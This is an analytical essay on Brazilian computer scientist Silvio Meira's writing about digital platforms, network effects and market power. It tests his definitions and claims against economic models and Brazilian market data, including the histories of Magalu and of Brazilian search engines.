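# Silvio Meira on digital platforms and the platform economy in Brazil

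## Who is Silvio Meira, and what does he mean by a platform?

Silvio Meira (born 1955) is a Brazilian computer scientist, company founder and business strategist who works in Recife, the capital of the north-eastern state of Pernambuco. He writes and lectures, mostly in Portuguese, on how digital platforms change the way companies compete. In everyday speech, a digital platform is an online service through which separate groups, such as shoppers and shops or passengers and drivers, deal with one another. The "platform economy" is the trade and work that pass through such services. Meira's own definition is more technical, and much of his advice to companies depends on it. He gives it most fully in *23 Anotações* (2023), a booklet of ten short essays for business readers.

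### Career and commercial interests

Meira earned a degree in electronic engineering in 1977 at ITA, Brazil's aeronautics institute, then a master's at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) and, in 1985, a doctorate in computing at the University of Kent. *A Construção do Futuro Digital em uma Trajetória de Inovação e Impacto*, a 2025 tribute by Garcia, Almeida and colleagues, is the fullest account of his career. Three of its four authors teach in Meira's old department and the tone is admiring, so it is more reliable on dates and posts than on his importance.

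Meira joined the UFPE faculty in 1978. In the 1990s, companies from São Paulo and the rest of the south-east were hiring whole graduating classes from his department. Meira, Fábio Silva and Ismar Kaufman founded CESAR in 1996 to give those graduates work locally. CESAR is a private, non-profit innovation centre that works on technical problems for industry and funds itself with the income. Meira was its chief scientist until 2014. In 2000 he helped found Porto Digital, a technology park that government, university and business set up in Recife's decayed historic centre. Garcia and colleagues report that by 2024 the park housed 475 companies with 21,551 workers and revenue of R$6.2 billion.

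Some of his posts have changed since. He is now professor emeritus at UFPE. The 2025 tribute names him as chair of Porto Digital's board, a different job from president of the park, which Pierre Lucena held in August 2026, according to Losada and Gazzi (2026) in *Porto Digital mira negócios mais complexos para impulsionar nova fase de crescimento*. The tribute also lists him as a member of the CDESS, the council of business leaders, trade unionists, academics and activists that advises Brazil's president, but he appears to have left when the council's term changed. The government published a new membership for 2025–2027 on 4 August 2025, as Costa (2025) reported in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President’s Advisory Council*, and the official list for 2026, gov.br's *Conselheiras e Conselheiros* (2026), does not include him.

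He has kept his seat at Magazine Luiza, the retail chain that Brazilians know as Magalu. Zonebourse's *Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira*, a profile on an investor site, dates his independent directorship to 2017, and in June 2026 another investor site, Simply Wall St, still listed him. In 2021 he also sat on the boards of CI&T, MRV and Tempest, according to the biography printed with an interview by Carreira, in *Qual o papel do líder na transformação digital da sua empresa?*

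Meira earns money from the subject he writes about. He is founder and chief scientist of TDS Company, a consultancy that designs digital strategies and products for businesses. The 2023 booklet ends with a list of the company's services, including a sprint of up to ten days to design, prototype and validate a digital product. TDS also runs strateegia, an online tool for group work on strategy. In *strateegia and the phygital world*, Meira and Neves describe their conceptual texts as material that feeds the tool. Meira tells readers that he is part of the company behind strateegia when he recommends it in the booklet, but he does not mention that he is a director of Magalu in the passage where he presents it as a business that is a platform.

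The booklet also has commercial partners. Meira wrote an e-book of 23 notes in December 2022, and ten of them came out in print in March 2023 as part of a project with the business newspaper *Valor Econômico* and the telecommunications company Embratel, which also included a web series. In the booklet, Meira comes very close to arguing that companies cannot survive without a platform strategy. A consultant who sells such strategies gains when companies believe this, though neither that interest nor the partnerships make his arguments wrong.

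### Figital space, and why 2006

Meira holds that the platforms worth a company's attention are "figital", his Portuguese version of the English "phygital". The word describes a single space with three dimensions. The physical dimension contains shops, goods and bodies. The digital one consists of computation, communication and control, where control means sensors that register the world and actuators that move things in it. The social one consists of people's connections, relationships and interactions. He told Carreira in 2021 that the physical world had not gone away, since nobody can download a *pão de queijo*, the Brazilian cheese bread. He meant that the digital dimension extends the physical world and the social one organises it, so a company that treats its website as a separate department misunderstands where it operates.

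Meira dates the birth of this space to 2006. The commercial internet had arrived in 1995, and it turned communication from something people paid for by distance and minutes into a connection at a fixed cost. Online shopping followed at once but took more than a decade to have a large effect. In Meira's account, the cost of starting a company fell in 2006. Until then, a founder had to find the capital for servers, routers, a building, air conditioning, generators and guards, and the opportunity had often passed before everything was in place. Cloud computing let founders rent all of it over the network and pay by volume, as with electricity. Software as a service, meaning finished programs that run on somebody else's machines, reduced the time they needed, as the cloud had reduced the capital.

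Smartphones then supplied the customers, eventually billions of them, and no company could train them or send them a manual. Phone makers could write only a small share of the programs people would want, so outsiders wrote the rest. This led to what Meira calls a "Cambrian explosion" of start-ups. Their products had to be usable without instruction. They began with as few functions as possible, and the companies improved them as they watched people use them.

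Meira speaks of three phenomena that emerged in 2006. Two are the cloud and smartphones, and the third is presumably software as a service. The date fits the cloud, since Amazon began renting out storage and computing power that year. It fits smartphones less well, because phones that ran software were on sale earlier, the iPhone came out in 2007, and Apple opened its App Store to outside developers only in 2008. Meira's explanation still holds if the date is off by two years, but 2006 works better as a label for a cluster of changes than as the "ground zero" he calls it.

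### The seven parts of a platform

Meira had the main elements of his definition well before the booklet. In slides for a talk in October 2017, he listed five foundations of business change. The first two were the internet of things, which connects physical objects, and the "internet of everything", which adds people, institutions, data and processes. The third, which he offered as the way to connect so much at a bearable cost, was open, programmable interfaces, or APIs, which are published ways for one program to request data or actions from another. Platforms came fourth, as a consequence of the first three, and networked markets fifth. In the 2021 interview he described a shorter chain, in which platforms, infrastructure and services allow a market of applications to grow around a company, and the applications mobilise ecosystems that both cooperate and compete.

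The version in Meira's booklet has seven parts, adding governance, interfaces and communities to the 2021 chain. A later paper by Meira, *Everything Platforms*, is on the research repository SSRN, dated 28 February 2025.

Magalu is Meira's own example, so it is a fair test of his definition. Fundamentei's *Magazine Luiza*, a company profile for investors, describes a retailer that sells its own goods in physical shops and online and also runs a marketplace for other sellers. A small shoe shop in the Pernambuco town of Caruaru could, for example, sell through this marketplace.

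**Infrastructure** comes first. Meira means mostly hardware, including buildings and vehicles as well as processors and data stores. Magalu's infrastructure includes its shops, a logistics arm called Magalog, and a cloud business. For the shoe shop, it is the van that carries the shoes and the server that stores their photograph.

**Services** are mostly software, such as catalogues, search, payment, routing and customer support. Here they include the product listing, the search box, the checkout, the payment company MagaluPay and the advertising service Magalu Ads.

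**Governance** sets the rules for using the infrastructure and services, from technical protocols to access rights and prices. For the shoe shop, these include the commission on each sale, the conditions for opening an account and the rules on returns. The ranking of search results is part of governance as well as services, because it decides which shop a buyer sees. Meira's definition doesn't specify who writes these rules. In a marketplace like this the owner does, which is in tension with his description of the spirit of platforms. He writes that old supply chains set out to "capture, order and control" their partners, while platforms "discover, enable and empower" them, but a marketplace owner can use commissions to do either.

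**Interfaces** are the points where insiders and outsiders access the infrastructure and services under those rules. The shop's owner can enter each shoe's details on a web page, or stock-control software can send the whole inventory through an API.

**Applications** are what people build on the interfaces. A software firm with no other tie to Magalu might write a program that synchronizes the shop's stock and prices across several marketplaces.

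**Communities** form when applications connect people into networks, and Meira says interactions and transactions happen there. This part of his definition fits retail worst, because although buyers leave reviews and answer one another's questions about sizes, most only make a purchase.

An **ecosystem** is the whole set of participants that create, deliver and capture value: the shoe shop, its buyers, the carrier, the software firm, the lender behind the instalment plan and Magalu itself. Meira counts people, organisations and things as participants, so a van that reports its own position would qualify.

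A company can build or buy the first four parts. The other three (applications, communities and ecosystems) depend on other people joining, which is driven by network effects, the gain to existing users when another one joins. Meira lists all seven in one long sentence without separating the two groups. Elsewhere in the same essay he writes that a platform "enables" an ecosystem, which makes the ecosystem a result of the platform rather than a part of it. This second usage is clearer, and it explains why a firm can spend heavily on infrastructure and software and still have no ecosystem.

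Meira also says that the ecosystem's use of a platform should keep changing the platform and the company, including who holds power inside the company. If a firm introduces a platform and these changes don't follow, he says, the project has failed.

### Does a platform have to be programmable?

Meira sets a condition that comes before the seven parts. Outside developers must be able to program the system, and so adapt it to needs that its makers did not foresee or chose not to serve. He takes this condition from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and later a venture capitalist, and sums it up as "if it isn't programmable, it isn't a platform". He concludes that nearly everything companies market as a platform is merely an information system on a network.

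Amazon Web Services clearly meets this definition, because it rents computing power to people who can write whatever software they like on it. A restaurant's ordering page clearly does not, since outside software has no way to connect to it.

Marketplaces are a harder case. The shoe shop can use an API to list and reprice its goods without help from anyone at Magalu. But an ordinary seller's interface doesn't let it change what the marketplace does for buyers, for example by adding a new way to search or a different kind of guarantee at the checkout. The shop has automated its own data entry, which is useful, but it hasn't adapted the marketplace to needs that the marketplace's makers never thought of.

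The difficulty is clear in Meira's next essay, which describes three kinds of market that platforms enable. In transaction markets, the platform connects suppliers with consumers. In innovation markets, it provides an architecture on which suppliers extend its functions. In information markets, it sorts, filters and matches data. Only innovation markets require outsiders to build on the system. He adds that very many platforms combine all three, which reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The same difficulty appears in his history of Amazon, where he writes that the company became an enabler of other people's retail businesses when it let them sell through its site, and doesn't mention programming.

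So Meira's essays use the word in two senses, and other writers also use it in more than one way. Helmond and van der Vlist (2024), in *Platform*, trace how the term moved from computing, where it was technical, to the centre of the study of digital media. *The platform as pizza*, an attempt at a taxonomy from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, discusses whether a platform's function is to be technical infrastructure or to connect supply with demand, and describes the term's meanings as slippery. Current usage is even looser. Utrecht University's *What are platforms?* counts Netflix and Deliveroo as platforms alongside Google, although nobody outside Netflix programs it in Andreessen's sense.

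The figital idea provides a decent defence of Meira's rule. He says that an outside program should be able to use a platform's interfaces to set agents in motion in the physical and social dimensions as well as the digital one. If the shoe shop's software can book a collection, choose a warehouse and start a refund by itself, it is programming a delivery fleet to a modest extent, and a marketplace that opens its logistics and payments like this can fairly be called a platform. But programmability is then a matter of degree, because a marketplace can open three functions or thirty, and Meira no longer has the clear distinction that let him dismiss nearly all self-styled platforms.

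Meira also writes that a "true" platform must be its own social network and its own search engine; otherwise it is "just a site". If people do not come to a service to look for things and deal with one another, its owner has to advertise to win each customer back for every sale, a cost Meira considers already unsustainable. Amazon Web Services passes Andreessen's test but would struggle with Meira's, since programmers do not go there to interact with one another. A marketplace with busy reviews and good search, but closed to outside code, would pass Meira's test and fail Andreessen's.

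Andreessen's rule is still useful for getting managers to ask what outsiders could make with their firm's systems, which they may never have considered. As a definition, though, it excludes businesses that Meira himself treats as platforms. His essays as a whole fit a weaker condition, that outsiders must be able to build or trade on the infrastructure and services, on terms that in practice the provider usually sets.

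## How do network effects become market power in his account?

The owner of a platform can set its terms only while outsiders have a reason to accept them. Meira finds that reason in network effects. Each new user makes the platform more valuable to the others, and that added value attracts still more users. A telephone, the textbook case, is worth more to its owner when more people have one. On a marketplace, the effect works mainly between buyers and sellers. A new buyer does little for existing buyers but gives shoe shops more reason to sell there, and more shops attract more buyers.

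Meira's argument, in the third essay of his 2023 booklet, begins with a platform that has no users and must find its first ones. Past a critical mass, network effects bring in more people and account for most of the service's value. Beyond a later saturation point, more users may add nothing. A platform that has grown this way may have market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing most of its customers to rivals. Meira mostly states these steps without defending them, and some are sounder than others.

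### Filling an empty platform

A new platform has what Meira calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Buyers and sellers each stay away because the other group is absent. He adds that a platform often needs a critical mass of users to have network effects, but needs some network effects to reach that critical mass.

Meira defines critical mass as the point beyond which taking part is worth more than it costs to join. Suppose joining costs R$60 in fees and time, and each existing member is worth R$2 to a newcomer. Joining is then worthwhile only when there are more than 30 members. A newcomer would lose R$20 by joining when there are 20 members but gain R$20 when there are 40, although the service is the same.

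In this example, 32 people would each gain R$2 if they joined together, but none of them would join alone. If they arrive one at a time and count only the members already there, the platform has to pay each person enough to break even. It pays R$60 to the first person, R$58 to the second and so on, down to nothing for the thirty-first, for a total of R$930. After that, people join without a subsidy. A real company might pay less, because some users join early, expecting others to follow. It might also pay more, because it rarely knows how small a subsidy each person would accept.

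Meira lists ways to get through this stage, including target groups, subsidies, exclusivity agreements and "envelopment", but doesn't explain how they work. In the example, a subsidy of R$40 per person would lower the threshold from 30 others to 10. A target group whose members already know one another would have the same effect if each member were worth R$6 to each of the others. Envelopment usually means drawing users of an existing product into a new one. Magalu had a similar advantage as a retailer because buyers already came for its own goods.

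Exclusivity agreements are different because they also affect competitors. A marketplace that signs up the best shoe shops on condition that they sell nowhere else fills its own catalogue while keeping its rivals' thin. Meira mentions these agreements only as a way to start a platform, but an established platform can also use them to keep newcomers from reaching critical mass.

### Rohlfs's telephone network

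The idea of critical mass is much older than the platforms Meira writes about. The American economist Jeffrey Rohlfs built a model of it in 1974, with telephones in mind, and Herscovici (2013), in *Economia de redes, externalidades e estruturas de mercado*, explains the model and its limits. Each person places some value on a complete network, one that everybody has joined. An incomplete network is worth that value multiplied by the share of people who have joined, and a person joins if the result is at least as high as the price:

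f × U ≥ p

Here f is the share of potential users on the network, U is the value a person places on the complete network, and p is the price.

In Herscovici's example, the price is $10. If the first users make up 20% of the potential total and value the complete network at $50, the network is worth $10 to them and they join. If the first users are only 9% of the total, the network is worth $8.10 to them even if they value the complete network at $90. They leave, and the network shrinks to nothing unless the company cuts its price to $8.10 or less. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, an empty network and a large one, with the critical mass between them.

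The price determines where that critical mass lies. Suppose the amounts people would pay to join a network that everyone else had joined are spread evenly from zero to $100. The highest price at which a network can survive is then $25, the same maximum as in Rohlfs's example. At a price of $10, the critical mass is about 11% of potential users, and a network that passes it grows to about 89%. At $5, the critical mass falls to about 5% and the network grows to about 95%. This is the argument for low introductory prices, and for running at a loss until enough people have joined.

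An owner might then raise the price. On the same assumptions, and if an extra user costs nothing to serve, revenue is highest at about $22, with two-thirds of potential users still on the network. But the critical mass at that price is one-third, so the network is much closer to collapse than it was at $10. Herscovici notes that Rohlfs himself doubted the strategy of starting with a low price and raising it later, because the increase could drive users away. Herscovici answers that switching costs can keep them from leaving, which makes it safer for the owner to charge more for the value that network effects create.

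Rohlfs's model supports Meira's account of critical mass, but the two differ on why growth stops. In Rohlfs's model, it stops when the people who haven't joined value the network too little to pay the price, even though existing users would gain if they joined. In Meira's account, it stops at saturation, when further users perhaps no longer add value for anyone.

The model also contains only one network, and Rohlfs assumes that moving to another market costs the consumer nothing. Herscovici considers this reasonable for American fixed-line telephones in the 1970s but wrong for later systems, in which fixed, mobile and internet calls compete. So the model explains how a network becomes large, but not why one owner would beat another.

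### Does value grow exponentially?

Meira says that network effects make value grow exponentially while the associated costs grow linearly. A simple way to test this is to count the connections that a network makes possible. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The table also counts every possible group of two or more users, and assumes that each user costs R$10 to serve.

| Users | Possible pairs | Possible groups | Cost |
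|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | R$100 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | R$200 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | R$400 |

When the number of users doubles, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples, which is quadratic growth. The number of possible groups grows exponentially, meaning that each additional user multiplies the total by about the same factor. The American computer scientist David Reed used this count of groups to argue that networks in which people form groups gain value exponentially. But in a network of 40 people, each person would belong to more than 500 billion possible groups, and nearly all of them would never meet.

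Meira's "exponentially" is mathematically wrong, but his business point holds if value keeps growing faster than cost, because value will eventually exceed cost. If each pair of users creates R$1 of value and each user costs R$10, 10 users create R$45 at a cost of R$100, and 40 users create R$780 at a cost of R$400. Value exceeds cost once there are more than 21 users.

A more serious problem is that many pairs are worth nothing. Two shoe buyers usually have no reason to deal with each other. If a marketplace has 36 buyers and four shops, only 144 of its 780 pairs could lead to a sale, while 20 buyers and 20 shops would give 400. People also have limited time. If nobody deals with more than 30 others, beyond 31 users the number of useful pairs grows only in proportion to the number of users. Meira allows for this in his remark on saturation, but he makes that remark shortly before the claim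 about exponential value and doesn't reconcile the two.

Meira treats "network effects" as a synonym for positive externalities, which are benefits to people outside a transaction. This leaves out cases where extra users reduce value, as when thousands of nearly identical listings make a good shoe harder to find.

Meira's claim that costs grow linearly fits some businesses better than others. Herscovici writes that most costs in a network industry are fixed and that an additional user costs almost nothing, so the average cost falls as the network grows. This describes software better than Meira's claim does. Delivery costs are closer to linear, because every pair of shoes needs space in a van. The figital platforms that interest Meira have both kinds of cost.

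Value to users is also different from income for the owner. Meira acknowledges that it is very hard for a platform to earn more than it spends, with or without network effects.

### How size protects the owner

Meira names several factors behind the market power of figital businesses. Economies of scale reduce the cost per user as a platform grows. Economies of scope make it cheaper to run several services together than separately, and the services may complement one another, as when a shoe buyer wants to pay in instalments. Search costs favour a site where people can find everything in one place. Switching costs discourage anyone who would lose something by leaving, such as a shop with years of good reviews. Newcomers face entry costs because they must pay for an audience as well as software.

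Meira links all of these to network effects, but some can exist without them. A cement plant, for example, has economies of scale but no network effects. A platform could therefore be powerful mainly because its costs per user fall as it grows, even if its users gain little from one another.

The earlier example shows how the network itself keeps a competitor out. A member of a network with 100 others gets R$200 of value from it. To move to an empty rival of equal quality, that member would give up the R$200 and pay R$60 to join, so the rival would have to offer the first person to move R$260.

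Easy switching can help the larger platform rather than its rival. In slides for Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in 2024, the economist André Rossi describes two equally good platforms, one of which starts with more users. If switching is easy, users of the smaller platform move to the larger one, and the market "tips". Rossi holds that in most cases one platform eventually monopolises the market. Low switching costs can thus speed up the leader's rise, while high ones protect it afterwards. Meira doesn't make this distinction in his list.

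It is also in tension with Meira's claim that competitors in analogue markets relied on entry barriers and controls, whereas the barriers around platforms depend on network effects, continuous innovation, reduced friction, and lower search and transaction costs. This fairly describes why people join, but switching costs are friction too, and they give a platform's owner power by making it difficult to leave.

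How far these advantages reach depends on the kind of market, which Meira divides into transaction, innovation and information. In transaction markets, network effects may be local. A passenger in Recife, for example, gains nothing from additional drivers in Porto Alegre. In innovation markets, users prefer the system with the most programs, and programmers prefer the one with the most users. Rewriting a program for another system is expensive, so an early lead can last. Information markets match users with one another by what they seem to have in common. More users can improve the matches, but a site that already has plenty of good ones gains less from additional users.

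In Meira's account, most platforms begin with an information service, move quickly into connections and transactions, and then enter adjacent markets, where they create new network effects. The economic reforms secretariat of Brazil's Finance Ministry, SRE (2024), described a similar process as a question for competition policy. One company may own several connected platforms that strengthen each other's network effects by promoting one another, and it may buy smaller companies to extend its power into other markets. Meira doesn't include acquisitions in his account of how platforms grow.

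Meira offers managers who want to create network effects "5Cs": connection, communication, curation, collaboration and communities. He doesn't define them, but writes that every network effect involves at least one. On a marketplace, connection could mean that a buyer finds a shoe shop, and communication could mean that the buyer asks about sizes. Curation could cover the reviews and rankings that separate good listings from bad. Sellers might collaborate with a software firm, or form a community that shares advice. The list is a reasonable design checklist, but a manager couldn't use it to estimate how many users a platform needs. Curation matters most for saturation, because good sorting lets a marketplace add shops without making it harder for buyers to find what they want.

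### When the advantage does not last

The R$260 barrier exists only if a person has to leave one network to join the other. Often people can use both, which economists call multi-homing. The first member of the new network would then keep the R$200 of value from the old one, and the rival would need to cover only the R$60 joining cost. The shoe shop can list its goods on several marketplaces, and software that synchronises its stock makes this easier. The digital rights group EFF (2025), in a submission on platform regulation in Brazil, lists obstacles to switching and multi-homing among the competition problems of digital markets.

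Multi-homing by one group may not be enough to prevent market power. If shops list on every marketplace but each buyer uses only one app, each marketplace is still the only route to its own buyers and can charge shops more for access to them.

Interoperability goes further, because it lets users of one service deal directly with users of another, as people do with e-mail. In the example, a person could leave the old network, still reach its 100 members and keep the R$200. Rossi's market would be less likely to tip, since the larger platform wouldn't offer access to more people. Herscovici likewise argues that compatibility between programs lowers switching costs and increases competition. Network effects remain, but no single owner controls them. An owner could still gain an advantage from economies of scale, so interoperability makes monopoly less likely without ruling it out.

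Differences between services can also leave room for several companies. Herscovici argues that suppliers of complex information goods compete largely on quality and variety, for users with different needs and experience. But he describes the resulting markets as oligopolies, so the alternative to one dominant company may be only a few differentiated suppliers.

A network can also shrink by the same process that made it grow. When enough people leave, it becomes less useful to those who stay, and below the critical mass they leave too. Google's Orkut was Brazil's leading social network until Facebook overtook it around the end of 2011, and it closed in 2014. Orkut lost its lead, but users moved to another dominant network.

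Meira discusses neither multi-homing nor interoperability in the essay. This is its largest gap, because both strongly affect whether the advantages he describes produce a monopoly.

### Relevant rather than dominant

At the end of the essay, Meira writes that the great challenge for a platform is to stay a relevant part of the whole and be the best at a few essential functions that enough people want and will pay for, not to become unique, dominant or a monopolist.

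This is sensible advice for most of his readers, whose companies have no prospect of dominating a market, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If advantages accumulate as he describes, a company that is best at an essential function could become dominant without trying, and one that aims only for relevance could lose to a rival that spends heavily to reach critical mass first. The advice works best where people can use several platforms at once or services interoperate, because a smaller platform can then survive beside a larger one.

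Meira's "golden rule", which he takes from the platform economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Geoffrey Parker, is to create more value than you capture. The rule doesn't prevent dominance either. In the network of 40 users, which creates R$780 of value, an owner could keep R$700 and still follow it.

In the booklet, Meira treats concentration mainly as a business fact. He explains where market power comes from, but he does not say who loses by it or propose a remedy. He may take a clearer position in *Everything Platforms*, which is more recent, or in the strateegia collection by Meira and Neves, which includes a text on network effects in figital ecosystems.

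Two passages in the booklet come closer to treating concentration as a harm. One concerns Brazilian newspapers, whose advertising moved to social networks and search engines, or "the" search engine, as Meira pointedly adds. He calls this a huge structural crisis, worst in regional and local news. But he presents it as an example of an asymmetric business model, his term for one that moves value from one market to another. He doesn't ask whether more competition in search would have left the newspapers better off. EFF lists the sustainability of journalism among the concerns raised by concentrated power in digital markets.

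In the other passage, on retail, Meira tentatively proposes a "universal law" for large online retailers that sell a wide range of goods from their own stock. He expects their profit margins to fall close to zero once software can compare almost everyone's prices and most shoppers look for goods digitally. He makes this conditional on preventing cartels from manipulating supply chains and prices, so he sees collusion as an obstacle to competition. But a single dominant marketplace could manipulate them without any agreement with other companies. His law also leaves out the commissions that a marketplace charges other sellers, which its owner could raise even while the margins on its own goods disappeared.

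## What does he say platforms mean for Brazilian companies and sovereignty?

Meira writes that to compete from 2023 on, every company must either be a platform that enables an ecosystem or take part in an ecosystem that a platform enables. He says companies that do neither have already disappeared or soon will.

He states the choice in at least three of the booklet's essays, but he predicts extinction in the one on figital space. In the essay on platforms, he concedes that the matter is much more complicated, since some platforms work out better than others.

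### Does every company have to choose?

The prediction is hard to test because Meira sets no date and doesn't say what counts as taking part in an ecosystem. He imagines a bar on a remote beach whose owner considers it entirely analogue. He argues that much of the bar's existence now depends on flows, the repeated exchanges between people, organisations and things that the sociologist Manuel Castells described. If that is enough to make the bar part of an ecosystem, almost every business in Brazil is part of one, and the threat of extinction applies to very few.

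Taking part could instead mean selling through digital channels. Tulio Chiarini of IPEA, the federal government's institute for applied economic research, reports in *Plataformização no Brasil* (2026) that 62% of Brazilian businesses did so in 2024. The other 38% were still trading without digital sales more than a year after Meira's warning. Some of them may yet fail, but they already seem to have lasted longer than "a short time".

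Of the businesses that did sell digitally, Chiarini reports that 81% used messaging services such as WhatsApp, 42% used social media and only 22% used marketplaces. A typical Brazilian company therefore joins the platform economy simply by answering customers' messages. This fits Meira's view that platforms are nearly everywhere, but it takes far less strategy than his essays recommend.

### Letting outsiders create the value

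For companies that want to run a platform, Meira summarises a 2021 article by Van Alstyne and Parker, the economists behind his golden rule. In his summary, a company gains most from coordinating what outsiders create and less from automating its own work. It gives partners tools and a market, and its managers shift from asking how the company makes money to asking how everyone involved can create value together. Meira calls this an inverted business model because the value comes from outside the company.

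A retailer that buys shoes at R$100 a pair and sells them at R$150 must sell 1,000 pairs to earn R$50,000, after first spending R$100,000 on stock. If it instead lets the shoe shop in Caruaru sell through its site for a commission of R$20 a pair, it needs 2,500 sales to earn the same amount, but the shop pays for the stock, chooses the styles and bears the loss if they don't sell. With the same costs and prices, the retailer captures R$20 of the R$50 that each sale creates, and the shop keeps the other R$30.

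The inverted model needs volume, and a company with few visitors can't get it by changing its managers' attitude. For most companies the realistic option is to join somebody else's ecosystem, but Meira gives little advice on this. He tells companies to create and keep adapting "your [presence on a] platform", and with the bracketed words the advice covers both platform owners and companies that use someone else's platform, though their problems differ. An owner needs to attract outsiders, while the shoe shop needs to know what it will do if the owner, who isn't obliged to follow the golden rule, raises the commission from R$20 to R$35 and halves the shop's profit.

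In the booklet, Meira says companies should stop treating the technology department as a service that carries out other departments' requests. He wants mixed teams of "genspecialists" to run the platform, meaning people who know one field deeply and also know that it won't solve a real problem by itself. He jokes that a company that can't attract such people is on its way to the cemetery of company registrations. Large firms can follow this advice more easily than a shop with four employees.

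In the essay on retail, he also warns retailers that their suppliers may cut them out, because factories can use digital services to reach consumers directly. He thinks retailers still have a chance to lead, because retail is well ahead of manufacturing in its figital transformation.

### Newspapers and copied start-ups

The newspapers that lost their advertising to search engines and social networks are a problem for Meira's rule that a company without a platform must join an ecosystem. They already took part in those ecosystems, which sent them readers, but they lost the advertising anyway and still had to create and deliver the news. Joining an ecosystem may be necessary for survival, but this case shows that it isn't sufficient, and the terms of joining matter at least as much.

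He is harsher about start-ups. He writes that Brazil has a structural problem because almost none of its start-ups has great global potential. Nearly everything they make is a "me too" version of something that exists elsewhere. The founders eventually sell to a global company that wants to enter Brazil without going through every step of learning about the market.

He supports this with investment figures for the third quarter of 2022, when investors made 7,936 venture deals worldwide, including 226 in Latin America, of which 105 were in Brazil. Brazil had about 1.3% of the deals and about 1.6% of world GDP. To match its share of GDP, it would have needed about 127 deals, only 22 more. These figures are weak support for his claim, though it may still be right. They cover a single quarter, and an unusual one, since Meira reports that venture investment had fallen 53% in a year. A count of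 deals also can't show whether the companies were original.

Chiarini offers better support, finding that Brazil has yet to produce a platform company of global scale. He cites iFood, a food-delivery service that is prominent in Brazil but doesn't expand abroad.

### Search and retail took different paths

Chiarini's article in the journal *Eptic* compares two Brazilian markets, and the history of the first is close to Meira's start-up story. In the 1990s, students at the State University of Rio de Janeiro built a search engine called Cadê?, modelled on services such as Yahoo. It became the fifth most visited portal in the country. Yahoo entered Brazil in 1999 and bought Cadê? in 2002.

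TodoBR, from researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, fits the "me too" label less well. It covered only the Brazilian web, about five million pages, and revisited them all within days. It handled Portuguese accents, and users could limit a search to one state, which helped them tell apart people with the same name. Google bought it in 2005, the year Google entered Brazil, according to Chiarini. The founders had made something original for local needs, but that alone didn't keep the business Brazilian-owned.

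Google has since held over 95% of the search market. Chiarini argues that the Brazilian services disappeared because foreign companies bought them for their innovations, not because they were inefficient. This is more convincing for TodoBR than for Cadê?, whose staff catalogued pages by hand when competitors were already indexing them automatically. Chiarini himself calls the manual cataloguing a major limitation once the web grew. Even a foreign company as large as China's Baidu failed to get established, closing its Brazilian search engine in 2015 and leaving the country by 2018.

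Retail marketplaces have stayed more open to competition. A competitor needs warehouses, vans, payment systems and relations with local sellers as well as software, and Brazilian retailers had many of these before they had websites. The best example is Magalu, which began as a shop in 1957, opened its online store in 2000 and began turning into a platform in 2015. It later bought the sports retailer Netshoes, the second-hand book marketplace Estante Virtual and the electronics seller KaBuM.

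Meira cites Magalu, whose board he sits on, as a business that is a platform, but gives no figures for it in that passage. In November 2024 its site had 72.5 million visits, more than any other Brazilian retail platform in Chiarini's data. Mercado Livre, the Brazilian arm of an Argentine company, had 252 million, Amazon 214 million and Singapore's Shopee 137 million. Those three had about two-thirds of the traffic. The 14 Brazilian sites in the sample together had about 192 million visits, fewer than Amazon alone. After years of following Meira's advice, Magalu was still a distant fourth in visits. Visits aren't sales or profits, though, and Magalu also sells in physical shops, so the comparison understates its business.

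Meira also describes an advantage Amazon gets from its cloud business, though he doesn't apply the point to Brazil. In 2021 the cloud division brought in 14% of Amazon's revenue but 74% of its operating profit, or US$18.5 billion, compared with US$6.3 billion from everything else. A Brazilian retailer that competes with Amazon on price therefore faces a company that can accept thin retail margins for a long time. Magalu has a cloud business too, but it is much smaller.

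New marketplaces are still opening. TikTok opened its shop in Brazil in May 2025, and the state postal company launched Mais Correios two months later. Chiarini sees no clear advantage yet in Mais Correios, although the postal company's delivery network reaches the whole country.

### How many platforms are Brazilian?

A count of companies gives a more cheerful picture. Chiarini uses an IPEA technical note that he wrote with Victo Silva, and the two of them drew on a list from ALAI, a Latin American association of internet companies. Of the 252 large platform companies on the list, 177 are Brazilian, or about 70%. The United States has 33 and China nine. The share varies greatly by sector:

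| Sector | Companies | Brazilian | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 75 | 54 | 2 |
| Delivery | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Digital content | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Social networks | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Search | 3 | 0 | 2 |

A count gives a clothing chain the same weight as Google, so it is a poor measure of power. The definition of a platform is also loose. The list includes Renner, Riachuelo and other retailers that turned their websites into marketplaces, and Meira would probably dismiss many of these as information systems on a network. ALAI drew up the list to estimate which companies an earlier bill on platforms would affect, and the many Brazilian names on it made the bill look like a burden on domestic business. The list covers only companies in a tax regime for annual revenues above R$78 million, so it leaves out most start-ups, the group Meira worries about.

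Still, the table matches the comparison of search with retail. There are many Brazilian companies among platforms that have to move goods around the country, but few among those that mainly handle information. Meira's figital idea could explain this difference, since local companies have advantages in the physical dimension that a foreign rival can't copy quickly. He doesn't draw that conclusion in the essay on retail.

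### Meira and digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's control over the digital infrastructure, data and services it depends on. Meira doesn't discuss it in the booklet's essays on platforms, network effects, figital space or retail. No interview, column or talk in which he takes a position on it turned up either, though one may well exist.

Three remarks in the booklet come near the subject. After his complaint about start-ups, Meira calls on Brazilians to take on the truly difficult problems and create world-class solutions "here". He writes that platforms matter to the future of governments, adding an emphatic "[isso!]" ("yes, that!"), but doesn't explain why. In the closing essay, he warns that organisations which make no time for their own future may be "captured" by the futures of others. That warning is about companies, though he says his proposal to make time for the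 future also applies to the economy and society. The remarks suggest that he wants Brazil to build more and copy less, but he doesn't say in them whether he objects to foreign ownership.

His central rule doesn't depend on who owns the platforms. If every Brazilian company sold through Amazon, advertised on Google and answered customers on WhatsApp, they would all satisfy the rule by belonging to ecosystems, but the country would have almost no say in how those services worked. A manager can reasonably ignore this because one company's choice won't change it, but a government can't ignore it.

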